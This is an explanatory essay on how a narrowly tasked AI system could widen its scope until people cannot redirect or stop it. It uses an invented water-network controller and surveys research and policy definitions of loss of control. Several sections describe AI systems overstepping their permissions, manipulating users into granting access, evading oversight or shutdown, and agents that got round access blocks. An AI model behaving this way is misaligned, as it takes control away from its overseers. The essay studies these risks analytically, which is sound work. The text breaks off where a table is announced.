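# How specialised autonomous AI systems could widen their scope and lead to loss of control

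## What the scenario is and when it counts as loss of control

In writing on AI risk, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In the familiar version, one very capable system escapes its makers' control. Control can also be lost gradually. An organisation gives an AI system one local task, the system monitors, influences or decides a little more each year, and eventually people find that they can neither redirect it nor manage without it. No single decision marks the change, and each step may look like an improvement.

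Researchers disagree about whether this could happen and what would cause it: the system's pursuit of its own goal, commercial competition, convenience for the people around it, or the combined effect of many such systems. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "tool", "access" and "control" each have several everyday meanings.

### The vocabulary

A *specialised system* is an AI system built or deployed for one bounded task, such as sorting parcels or monitoring a boiler. The term refers to the system's task, whatever the abilities of the underlying model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes narrow AI, which performs one specific task or a few very similar ones, from general-purpose AI, which can perform a variety of tasks. A company can buy a general-purpose model and use it only to sort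 parcels. This specialised system has far more ability than its task requires, and some definitions of loss of control depend on that difference.

A *tool* returns information or a recommendation and leaves the action to a person. An *agent* chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over several steps; the Report's glossary adds that it does so "with little to no human oversight". A program that forecasts water pressure is a tool, and one that turns the valves is an agent, but some programs are hard to classify. A program that proposes a valve setting and waits for a click has a "human in the loop", a person who reviews and approves each action before it happens. If that person clicks after half a second, four hundred times a day, the program is nominally a tool but works like an agent.

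*Scope* is everything a system may observe, influence or decide, and *scope expansion* is any growth in it. An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity through which a system can affect the world, such as a network connection, and a *permission* is an authorisation to use an affordance. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research use these two terms and add a third factor, the *deployment context*, which is the system's intended use and the surroundings in which it runs. For example, a cable from a controller to a valve is an affordance, and the rule that the controller may move the valve between a fifth and four fifths open is a permission. The fact that the valve supplies a city is part of the deployment context and makes the deployment high-stakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses nearly the same three factors but calls them access, permissions and criticality.

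Stix and colleagues chose these three factors because they lie outside the model. Nobody yet understands well how a model's capabilities and inclinations contribute to loss of control, but operators can already disconnect a cable or withdraw a permission. Physical access and permission are also separate. A controller wired to a valve can open it without permission if only a written rule forbids it, whereas a controller with permission but no connection cannot open it at all.

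### A water network, step by step

In an invented example, a city's water company installs an AI controller in one hilly district. Its task is to keep the pressure in the district's pipes steady, which it does by adjusting the district's own pumps and valves. Pipes then burst less often, and residents at the top of the hill stop complaining.

However, the district shares a water main with a neighbouring district, and pressure on the hill dips whenever that district fills its reservoir. The controller begins to operate the neighbour's valves as well. The largest remaining disturbance is then a factory that draws a lot of water at the start of each shift. The controller begins to regulate the factory's intake and spreads the draw over an hour, which people at the factory hardly notice.

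The next problem is that the company runs its pumps when electricity is cheap, so pressure drops when a price spike makes it switch them off. The controller starts setting the pumping times, and it follows the electricity market so that the tanks are full before an expensive hour begins. Demand still peaks at seven in the morning, when households shower. Charging more for water at seven and less at nine would flatten the peak, so the controller starts setting household tariffs too.

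Meanwhile the people who used to do these jobs leave. Two valve operators retire, the factory's water engineer takes another job, and the company leaves the night dispatcher's job vacant. The tariff committee still meets twice a year to confirm figures it cannot recalculate. The operating manual predates the new pumping schedules. One winter the company wants to take the controller out of service for a week and finds that nobody can run the network by hand.

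The pressure on the hill has been excellent throughout. The controller's task never changed, it deceived no one, and nothing broke.

### Who widened the scope

The phrase "comes to operate" leaves out the most important fact, which is who widened the scope. In the example of the neighbour's valves, perhaps the installer set up one login for the whole main, so the controller's commands reach those valves too. The controller sends one, the pressure steadies, and it keeps sending them. In that case the system took the wider scope itself, because it could operate the valves but nobody had given it permission to.

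The engineers may instead have noticed the dip, held a meeting and connected the valves themselves, for a reason most careful people would accept. In that case, people gave the system its wider scope. A stricter login would not have prevented this, because the people with the password wanted the valves connected.

Scope can also grow while the controller and its permissions stay the same, because the surroundings come to depend on the system. Suppose the factory scraps its own storage tank after two years of perfect supply, and the neighbouring district stops servicing its backup pump. A change of settings that would once have gone unnoticed now halts a production line. An auditor who only compared this year's list of permissions with last year's would miss the system's greater influence.

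Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes two of these routes. In a "human-led" trajectory, developers and deployers deliberately put capable systems into high-stakes settings with wide affordances and permissions, perhaps because they underestimate the risk or want short-term gains. In an "AI-led" trajectory, advanced systems exploit vulnerabilities to extend their own access beyond what operators intended. Apollo expects the two to combine in practice. For example, a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more access. The playbook doesn't treat dependence as a separate route, probably because its account is about access, and dependence can grow without any change in access.

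Apollo's main remedy is the principle of least privilege, an old rule from computer security that a system should have only the permissions its task requires. This rule is hard to apply in the water network. Once the controller operates the neighbour's valves, a burst pipe in the neighbouring district upsets the pressure on the hill, so the controller needs sensors in that district too. An informal label for such a case is a *self-setting perimeter*, meaning that the system's own operation determines the boundary of what it monitors or acts on. As the perimeter grows, so does the minimum that the task requires, and an engineer who follows the rule faithfully will approve each extension. Why a purely local goal should have this effect is a separate, quantitative argument.

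### Where the definitions draw the line

There is no agreed point in this scenario at which control is lost. Stix and colleagues surveyed definitions of loss of control in the AI literature and in other safety-critical industries and found no consensus in either. In car safety, for example, the phrase can mean that the vehicle has rotated away from the driver's intended path. The choice of definition matters because, in a law or safety policy, it determines which events somebody has to report or prepare for. In the water company's case, three definitions place the loss of control at quite different dates.

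The strictest definition is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which words it in two ways. Its executive summary and glossary describe scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Its chapter on the subject describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". Under either wording, the steps involving the neighbouring valves, the factory, the pumping times and the tariffs do not count as loss of control, because the company could have reversed each one in a week or two. Only the last stage, when nobody can run the network by hand, might count.

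Even in that case, the two wordings may give different answers. The water company could rehire its retired operators, rebuild the manual stations and accept a year or more of poor pressure while people relearn the work. That would be ruinous, so it plausibly meets "extremely costly", but it is also a clear path, so a reader who applies the glossary would conclude that the city has an expensive problem and has not lost control. It is also doubtful that the controller is "outside of anyone's control". The glossary defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it, and the company can still halt the controller, although this would also stop the water.

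The Report also restricts loss of control to general-purpose AI. So does *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, which defines it as a failure of human oversight to constrain "an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. If the water company's controller is a purpose-built pressure regulator, it could cut off a whole city's water without meeting either definition, whereas a controller running on a general-purpose model could qualify. Connecting the regulator to more valves would not obviously make it general-purpose, because the glossary distinguishes narrow from general-purpose AI by the range of tasks that a system can perform or was designed to perform. One could still argue that a regulator which ends up setting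 tariffs and trading against electricity prices is no longer narrow.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is at the other extreme. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. It treats a loss-of-control scenario as one kind of "adverse AI incident" and would require the Department of Energy to evaluate how likely such incidents are. The definition, which Stix and colleagues quote in full, lists several kinds of behaviour joined by "or", including acting contrary to instructions, altering safety constraints without authorisation and subverting shutdown. Another item, which bears directly on scope expansion, covers a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". That item does not mention irreversibility or great damage. The list ends with a system that "otherwise behaves in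 an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". A lawyer might argue that the harm condition also applies to the earlier items, but the grammar attaches it to the last one.

On that reading the water company loses control on the day the controller first moves a neighbouring valve that nobody meant it to move, even if an engineer could lock it out again within the hour. But suppose that the engineers connected the valve themselves, and later approved the factory, the pumping times and the tariffs. Then every step lies within the scope that the operators intended, and the bill's phrase may not apply at any point, including the winter when nobody can run the network. The same definition catches a trivial overreach and can miss the outcome that matters most. (Whose intention counts is itself unclear. The firm that designed the controller may have intended one district, and the company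 that operates it four.)

Stix and colleagues try to solve this problem by dividing loss of control into three degrees. They reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios, and rated them by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). They used economic impact as a proxy for both, on scales they call arbitrary, and they warn that the boundaries between the degrees are not exact.

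*Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. They fall below the economic threshold at which U.S. homeland-security planning counts an event as national-level. *Bounded* loss of control covers events that cause great damage or suffering and are difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control covers events that are permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction.

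If the controller closes the factory's intake at the wrong moment and ruins a day's production, that is a Deviation. If it fails in the final winter and a large city goes without water for weeks, the event could be Bounded, depending on the damage. No water network reaches Strict. But all three degrees classify events, and most of the story consists of gradual changes, such as operators retiring and the committee forgetting how to calculate a tariff, which can't be placed on either axis. Apollo's term "state of vulnerability" describes a condition that precedes an event, but it applies only to highly advanced systems that a single malfunction could turn into a Bounded or Strict case. Stix and colleagues also leave human disempowerment out of their taxonomy because they consider it too uncertain. This excludes gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society as AI replaces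 them in many small steps. The water company's story would be an example if it happened at many companies at once.

### Passive and active loss of control

Much of the mismatch comes from the distinction between active and passive loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies an accident analysis method from safety engineering, defines loss of control as active when an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control. It is passive when people stop exercising meaningful oversight, for whatever reason, which can happen without any misbehaviour by the AI system.

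The loss is passive when the engineers connect each valve and the staff gradually leave. It would be active if an operator closed the neighbour's valve and the controller reopened it, or if the controller sent false readings to the control room. Using a badly configured login falls between the two, since the controller exceeds its permission without resisting anybody. Active loss also requires a far more capable system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists abilities such as deception, evasion of oversight, long-term planning and self-replication. It judges, from evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems did not have these abilities at the necessary level, and a footnote limits its chapter to active scenarios. Passive loss can still happen with a pressure controller that has none of these abilities, so the Report's doubts about present capabilities apply much less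 to passive loss than to active loss.

Other sources include both kinds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" and covers both systems that undermine human control and control that people cede passively. It adds that loss of control could come about through gradual, systemic change. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the Report's "extremely costly or impossible" and divides the costly cases into adversarial and accidental ones. His accidental category includes people who depend on AI systems for so long that they lose skills or control over infrastructure, or become unable to agree to switch the systems off. He argues that governments need escalating responses to an adversary, because it adapts to countermeasures, but that accidental loss calls for automatic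 circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. In the water network, a circuit-breaker would help only if there were a backup, such as a reserve tank or a crew who still knew how to operate the valves.

The accident-analysis paper also treats it as a hazard when people's well-being depends on the correct operation of a system they no longer control, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The water company fits that description well during the years of excellent pressure, which Apollo's degrees don't cover.

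*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and shifts attention from the AI to the people affected. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose control without the AI gaining it, and they can lose it to systems far below superintelligence. Control also depends on which person or group is considered, and at what level. When the controller begins to set tariffs, a household that has to shower at seven loses some control over its bills, while the company has, if anything, more control over its pipes.

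The definition does not require people to control the AI system. A city that wants steady water pressure and reliably gets it is in control of its water, even if no resident could turn a valve. But suppose the city then wants something different, and in a dry summer the council orders low pressure everywhere to reduce leaks. If the controller accepts the new target and the taps still run, the council is in control. By now, however, the factory has no tank, the pumping schedule assumes full reservoirs, and the tariffs have led half the city to draw its water at nine. If the order leaves the top of the hill dry and nobody knows which setting to change, the council has lost control. It may have lost it several years earlier and had no occasion to find out.

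## The view that specialised tools stay within limits people set

The water company's controller could turn valves from its first day. One group of researchers thinks much of the danger starts when a system is given that kind of control, and that people can avoid it. They would give each AI system a bounded task, leave important decisions to people and write down what the system may access or control. They also argue that people would give up little by doing this, because narrow systems can deliver nearly everything people want from AI. They disagree with one another about what would keep the systems within their limits.

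### Advice without action

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) as a possible recipient of donations. The small research organisation expected advanced AI to maximise some goal, and worked on making that goal harmless. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky objected that it had neglected a safer design, and gave Google Maps as an example. The program plans routes far better than he can, but it only scores the possible routes and displays the best one. He can take that route, change the settings or ignore the suggestion, and the program has no reason to trick him.

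Karnofsky divided the work of such a program into two steps. First, it calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given an existing set of data. Then a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely results and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can have the program report its calculation instead of acting on it. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all existing software. He expected the same of AI with general abilities, though he said he was not highly confident.

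Karnofsky's tool also takes its data as fixed. If more data would improve the answer, it displays a proposal to collect them, so a person decides what it observes. In the water network, such a tool would show the night dispatcher that a sensor and a new valve setting in the neighbouring district would steady the pressure on the hill. The dispatcher would then decide whether to extend the tool's scope.

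This only works if the dispatcher really considers the requests. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who also want people to stay in control, expect little from this arrangement. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation. Either the person becomes a rubber stamp, or a less safe system without the approvals wins the business. Karnofsky himself allowed for some loosening. Once particular steps of human review had proved reliable, he suggested, people could let the system skip them when it collected data. That is sensible engineering, but a dispatcher who stops checking sensor requests after a thousand good ones has followed his advice and has also let the system decide what it observes. (Eliezer Yudkowsky and the writer Gwern Branwen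 both wrote replies to the tool proposal, Gwern's mainly about the economic pull towards agents.)

Even an attentive dispatcher can be misled if developers train the system on the wrong measure. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, explains the problem in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). To put his argument in symbols, suppose the outcome is worth *V* if the dispatcher follows a suggestion and *W* if he doesn't, and the system's wording persuades him with probability *p*. If developers score the system on the pressure that actually results, its expected score is *pV* + (1 − *p*)*W*. When *V* is greater than *W*, this rises with *p*, so the system scores better with more persuasive wording, even if that wording plays down a risk.

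Developers can instead score the system on the result *given that the dispatcher follows the suggestion*. The expected score is then *V* however persuasive the system is, which removes one incentive to manipulate people. The estimate of *V* can still be wrong, though, and Drexler notes that people depend on the system to assess the options well. He also warns that developers who compete for users may reward whatever advice people find appealing, which brings the incentive back.

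In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but takes no actions in it. One component generates theories that could account for the observed data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with explicit probabilities. The system would have no goals that wider control could serve, so it would have no incentive to seek it. The researchers also suggest using it as a guardrail to check the actions of agents that other people still build.

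For the water company, a Scientist AI could estimate the chance that opening the neighbour's valve would drain a reservoir. But a technician could write a short script that asks it every minute which valve setting is most likely to keep the pressure steady, and sends the answer to the valve. The script and the model together would be an agent, even though the technician had not changed the model. So the proposal, like Karnofsky's, relies on nobody connecting the answers to the machinery.

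### Tasks that end

Drexler's own proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, allows AI systems to act. A service is any system that performs a task, including driving a car, and each has a bounded purpose and limited resources. General ability comes from being able to develop new services on demand, which becomes easier as people automate the many tasks that make up AI research. His slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), list the default goals of a single general agent as "resources, autonomy" and that of a service as "task completion".

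On this view, specialised systems stay within limits largely because their tasks end. Google's translation system, in Drexler's example, has no goal beyond translating the sentence in front of it. Making it more intelligent wouldn't change that, and acquiring more computers or protecting itself from shutdown would waste effort. If developers also penalise a system for side effects and for the computing power it uses, better optimisation removes whatever the task doesn't need. Drexler also relies on control over information, since a component can't use or pass on information it never received, even if nobody understands how the component works inside.

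The water company could follow this model by replacing its controller with four services. A forecaster predicts tomorrow's demand and stops at midnight. A scheduler turns the forecast into a pumping plan within an electricity budget. A regulator adjusts the valves on the hill and receives readings only from sensors there. An adviser prepares several possible tariffs for the committee.

Drexler expects people to keep making strategic decisions, because these usually leave time to compare alternatives. The need for speed can force people to give AI direct control of missile defence or financial trading. Where there is more time, he argues, "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options." A tariff committee that meets twice a year fits this argument well, provided that its members can still judge the options.

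The pressure regulator fits this view less well, because keeping the pressure steady is a task without an end. Drexler holds that essentially all practical tasks are, or can be made, bounded in scope and duration, and engineers could divide this one into days. A plan that covers only Tuesday gains nothing from control over the neighbour's valves next year, so the division removes the system's reason to expand. But the valves, the tanks and the staff's skills carry over from one day to the next, and none of the daily services is responsible for maintaining them. Engineers can also widen the system's scope themselves, by giving Wednesday's regulator one more valve to control than Tuesday's.

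The services may also combine. The forecast determines the pumping schedule, the cost of pumping affects the proposed tariffs, and the tariffs affect when households shower. The forecaster then learns from the new pattern of demand. If the committee always accepts the first tariff on the list, the four services regulate the whole city's water in a closed loop, although none of them was assigned that task. Drexler warns that coupled services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents. He asks for more research on the conditions that would prevent this, so this part of his case is incomplete.

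In a retrospective four years after *Reframing Superintelligence* was published in 2019, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, but that large language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. This weakens his argument from cost. In 2019 he wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, because developers would not pay for abilities that the task didn't need. But a general-purpose language model can translate a letter and plan a delivery round, and companies often find it cheaper to use such a model than to train a small one for each job. Many specialised systems therefore contain the abilities that his argument was meant to exclude. This change affects his controls on information and resources less, because engineers impose them from outside the model.

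### Who decides how much to delegate

Narayanan and Kapoor put most of their trust in organisations. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they describe loss of control as a chain in which growing capability gives AI systems power, and that power leads to loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but they think people can prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt this and concentrate on making powerful systems share human aims.

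In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend methods drawn mostly from ordinary engineering, such as audits, continuous monitoring, least privilege, circuit-breakers, and designs that let people reverse an action. They cite nuclear reactors, where tightly scoped automatic tools handle tasks that require superhuman speed and people control the plant as a whole. They also predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI and specifying its tasks.

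Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies have reason to keep paying for human control of AI, because organisations extend trust to a technology gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws on the way, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it anything important to do. The two also expect that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be profitable. In their account, Waymo deployed its self-driving cars cautiously and came out ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They believe the difference in safety helped cause the difference in success.

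Narayanan and Kapoor recognise exceptions, such as social media companies, which had weaker incentives because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product and regulators acted slowly. They leave military AI out of their analysis. They also describe letting AI complete larger tasks from end to end as an "ever-present temptation", but they expect the resulting loss of legibility and control to act as a natural check.

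The water network is a hard case for that check. Gradual trust filters out systems that fail visibly on small jobs, but this controller keeps the pressure steady in one district, so a careful company would give it a second. The harm appears only when the company tries to withdraw the system, by which time the people who could have replaced it are gone. The controller has no defect that would explain their departure, and in this respect the case resembles social media more than self-driving cars.

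An audit could still catch the problem if the auditor asked the staff to run the network by hand for a week. But Narayanan and Kapoor describe audits as assessments of how well a system fulfils its stated goals, and the controller would easily pass that kind of audit. Their approach does not rule out a manual test, though somebody would have to order it and accept a week of poor pressure. In a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they argue for investment in resilience, the ability to cope when something goes wrong, and against extraordinary restrictions on the technology. They also discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. This reluctance is a serious difficulty for their position, since a city needs reserve tanks and trained crews if the gradual check fails.

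Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would rather set the boundary in law. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He proposes limits, including caps on computing power, to keep companies from building systems with all three. They could still develop what he and the Institute call "tool AI", which lacks at least one of these traits.

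Aguirre's "tools" therefore include systems that act, as long as they are narrow enough. A self-driving car would qualify, and so, presumably, would a purpose-built pressure regulator. His law might stop the company from handing its network to a general agent, yet allow the regulator to take on the neighbour's valves, the factory and the pumping times one after another. To prevent this, the law would have to treat a wide enough scope as a form of generality, and it is not obvious how wide that would be.

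### Limits that someone writes down

In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems, and many news reports described them as having gone rogue. A scholar of technology law rejects that description in Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026). The scholar argues that if people don't specify what software may do, nobody should be surprised when it tries every option that serves its objective, and that computer scientists have understood this for decades. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, similarly says in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* that much apparent autonomy is an agent filling in blanks that people left in its instructions. His company has a commercial interest in better controls, but the remedies are standard: giving agents only the access they need and checking their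 accounts of their actions against independent records.

This diagnosis fits the version of the water story in which the installer set up one login for the whole main and nobody told the system where the district ended. It fits less well when an agent gets around an obstacle, as one did before it entered an Australian government website. An access block is already a specified limit, so in that case the failure was in enforcement. Degioanni's standard covers this, since he doesn't count a boundary as effective if an agent can talk its way around it.

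The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) calls one of these cases a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually produce, however careful their operators are. If the label is right, clearer instructions would make such events less common but would not eliminate them.

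An older, more fundamental objection is that people cannot write adequate limits because they cannot foresee every way to reach a goal. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the example of a superintelligent system told to cure cancer without harming the patient. That instruction does not forbid stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. If people added those two prohibitions, other harmful methods would still be allowed, and a more capable system would find more of them. Similarly, the water company could forbid its controller to operate the neighbour's valves and the factory's intake, but its engineers might never think to mention household tariffs.

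Part of Drexler's reply is that nobody needs to assign such a task. Medical research consists of many activities, such as designing experiments, reviewing proposals and running trials, and the law already requires human oversight of several of them. He also argues that limiting a system's resources and information can prevent harms nobody has thought of, because the plans that lead to them need resources the system doesn't have.

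An allow-list in computer security applies the same idea by naming the permitted actions and blocking everything else. The company could let its regulator read twelve sensors on the hill, move forty valves between a fifth and four fifths open, and draw at most 300 cubic metres an hour from the shared main. The regulator then could not change tariffs, even though nobody had thought to forbid it. The fixed budget also limits the permitted actions, so the regulator cannot take more than 300 cubic metres an hour, however ingenious its scheme.

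If the list is short and the enforcement works, I find no good answer to this reply for actions the system takes directly.

An allow-list limits which actions a system can take, but not what effects those actions have. For example, the regulator could lower the pressure in the neighbouring district without touching a valve outside its own, by filling the hill's tank just before that district starts to refill its reservoir. Some entries, such as "may send messages to staff" and "may use the internet", also permit a far wider range of actions than they appear to.

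A list of the equipment the system can control also doesn't stop the factory from scrapping its storage tank, and the company can always add to the list. Under the original list, residents at the top of the hill still complain about dips in pressure. The engineers know that connecting one particular valve would stop the complaints, and the limit lasts only as long as they are willing to leave that valve unconnected.

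## The view that competition turns tools into agents

In proposals like Karnofsky's, an AI system calculates the best action and a person decides whether to take it. Several writers respond that competition turns such tools into agents. For example, engineers who would rather not connect a valve to the system may change their minds if a rival company has connected its own and offers the same service for less. Some of these writers add that tools and agents were never very different.

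### What a planner already contains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky had criticised, replied to him in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He accepted that a system which only makes plans might be the right design. But he thought it would pose most of the same problems as an agent, because it needs most of the same parts. To find a good plan, either system must work out what the user wants, predict what each action would cause and search among more actions than it can check one by one.

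He used the Rubik's Cube to show how much activity the word "calculate" can cover. Any position of the cube has a solution of at most 20 moves, but researchers needed about thirty years to find a method that always produces one, and they had to develop new mathematics and write new programs to do it. A planner that beat people at problems like this would have to do original research and write its own code. It would still be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because all of this would happen before it displayed anything.

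A planner's explanation to its user can also fail. If a user asks the chess computer Deep Blue why he should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a cancer drug, nobody may be able to confirm that the resulting protein folds as predicted. The user then has to accept the plan on trust.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software naturally makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars correct skids without human approval. He thought people overestimate how much software gives advice because they only notice the software that communicates with them. In other software, human input usually takes too much time or effort, or adds too little.

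These arguments show that a planner could be dangerous while it is still a tool, but not that it would become an agent. They also leave open how much protection a person's approval gives, a question that Yudkowsky admitted he had made little progress on stating precisely. In the water network, approval could give quite a lot of protection, because a dispatcher who knows that the neighbouring reservoir is under repair can reject a suggestion without understanding how the system arrived at it.

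Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made a more direct argument in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal using only the resources they control, one of those resources is the AI system itself. The more capable the system is, the more a good plan will use it, so for almost any goal the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this without saying so, by leading people to consult the system often and always follow its advice. Armstrong's claim is about which plan would score highest, so despite the word "want" in his title, the system doesn't need to have desires.

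This depends on which plans the system can consider. If the water company's program only ranks settings for forty valves, it can't suggest "connect me to the valves". A general-purpose model could easily suggest that if the company asked it for the cheapest way to stop the complaints on the hill. A human consultant could too, and it might be good advice. One commenter objected that a tool told to complete a finite task and stop would not create an agent that carried on. Another pointed out that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. Armstrong called his argument "somewhat weaker" than an earlier one of the same kind.

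### What a person in the loop costs

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives two reasons to expect people to build AI agents even if no tool AI ever recommends becoming one. One is that a company gains an advantage over its rivals by removing people from a process, because this saves time and salaries. Narayanan and Kapoor object to having a person approve every action for a similar reason.

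Gwern relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes. Suppose the water company's program needs 4 seconds to choose a valve setting and the dispatcher needs 56 seconds to read and approve it. A program ten times as fast would cut the total from 60 seconds to 56.4, a saving of 6 per cent. Removing the dispatcher would make the original process 15 times as fast and the improved one 141 times as fast. In general, if the machine takes *m* seconds and the person takes *h*, removing the person multiplies the speed by 1 + *h*/*m*. This gain grows as the machine gets faster, even if the person's speed stays the same.

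Whether removing human approval is worthwhile depends on what a delay costs. For example, two companies might compete for contracts to run water networks, each with pumps that use 10 kilowatt-hours a minute. Twenty times a day, the price of electricity jumps by 40 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a dispatcher has to approve each shutdown, a one-minute delay costs $4 each time, or about $29,000 a year. The five dispatchers needed to cover every shift cost another $300,000 a year, so most of the saving from removing them would come from their salaries. In high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, the delay itself would be crippling.

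Now suppose that without a dispatcher a wrong command would cause a $10 million flood once in twenty years on average, and that an attentive dispatcher would prevent it. The dispatchers then save $500,000 a year in expected damage and cost $329,000, so the company should keep them. But a rival that dismisses its dispatchers has a 77 per cent chance of getting through five years without a flood (0.95 to the fifth power), and spends about $1.6 million less over that time. A city comparing the two companies would probably see equal safety records and a lower price from the rival.

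So competition can remove a person who is worth employing, because the savings come every year and the losses are rare. The result would reverse if an insurer charged the rival for its expected floods, or if a law required a dispatcher. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to persist. The pressure would also be weaker for an ordinary water company, since residents can't switch to another set of pipes.

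The calculation depends on the dispatcher catching errors, and Gwern doubts that people keep doing so as the machines improve. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the players mainly chose among moves that the programs suggested. By about 2007, on Gwern's account, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. If the same happened in the water company's control room, the dispatchers would prevent fewer floods and might cause some, and the $500,000 would shrink.

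### Better predictions through action

Gwern's other reason is technical, and he considers it more important. He argues that agents are better than tools even at prediction, because a system learns faster when it can choose its own data, computations and experiments.

Suppose that the water company wants to know the pressure at which an old pipe begins to leak, and knows only that it lies between 0 and 10 bar. With tests at random pressures, it would need about two thousand to find the answer to within a hundredth of a bar. If it chooses each pressure based on the last result, it can test 5 bar first, then 2.5 or 7.5, and keep halving the remaining range, so that ten tests are enough. For simple problems like this, the number of tests needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). But someone or something has to set the pressure for each test, and a forecasting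 program could do this efficiently if it controlled a valve.

Gwern finds the same advantage at many levels. Programs can choose which part of an image to examine closely, how long to work on a problem, which examples to learn from and how to design other programs. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict moves in human games and then played against itself. He credits self-play with raising it from professional to superhuman strength. He also gives a proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose only to answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it shouldn't act. It also compares the best possible systems and leaves out cost and reliability, which a company has to consider.

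Many of these choices take place inside the developer's computers. A program that selects its own training images has some agency, but that does not give it control of a water main. The company could use every such technique and still have a dispatcher approve each valve setting. The technical argument is a reason to give up that approval only when the useful experiments involve the pipes themselves.

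Language models have also complicated the argument. They acquired very broad abilities mainly by predicting text that people had already collected, without running experiments, so tools did not lag as far behind agents as Gwern's essay would suggest. But Gwern writes in a later note that he had regarded the danger of agent-like planning inside a tool as mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate agents after being trained only on prediction.

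### A causal test of agency

Gwern doubts that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, is still one. Google presumably tests different versions on users to increase traffic and advertising revenue, and it learns from the journeys of drivers who follow its directions. He suggests that the service has become an agent that acts through its users. Settling such cases requires a definition of an agent that doesn't depend on whether the system carries out the actions itself.

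*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition based on cause and effect, in which a system is an agent if it would change its behaviour when its actions had different effects on the world and it could learn of the change. In one example, a mouse stands on an icy floor with one square to its left and one to its right. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the cheese is on the right. Going right wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this, it will start going left, so it is an agent. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay where it is if the pipe became wider.

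The researchers also test what the agent's goal is by cutting causal links. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse no longer responds to how slippery the ice is. This implies that its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

In the water network, the experiment would be to replace a valve with one that works backwards, closing when commanded to open. The table shows how the test applies to four versions of the controller. When a version only gives advice, the dispatcher usually follows it.

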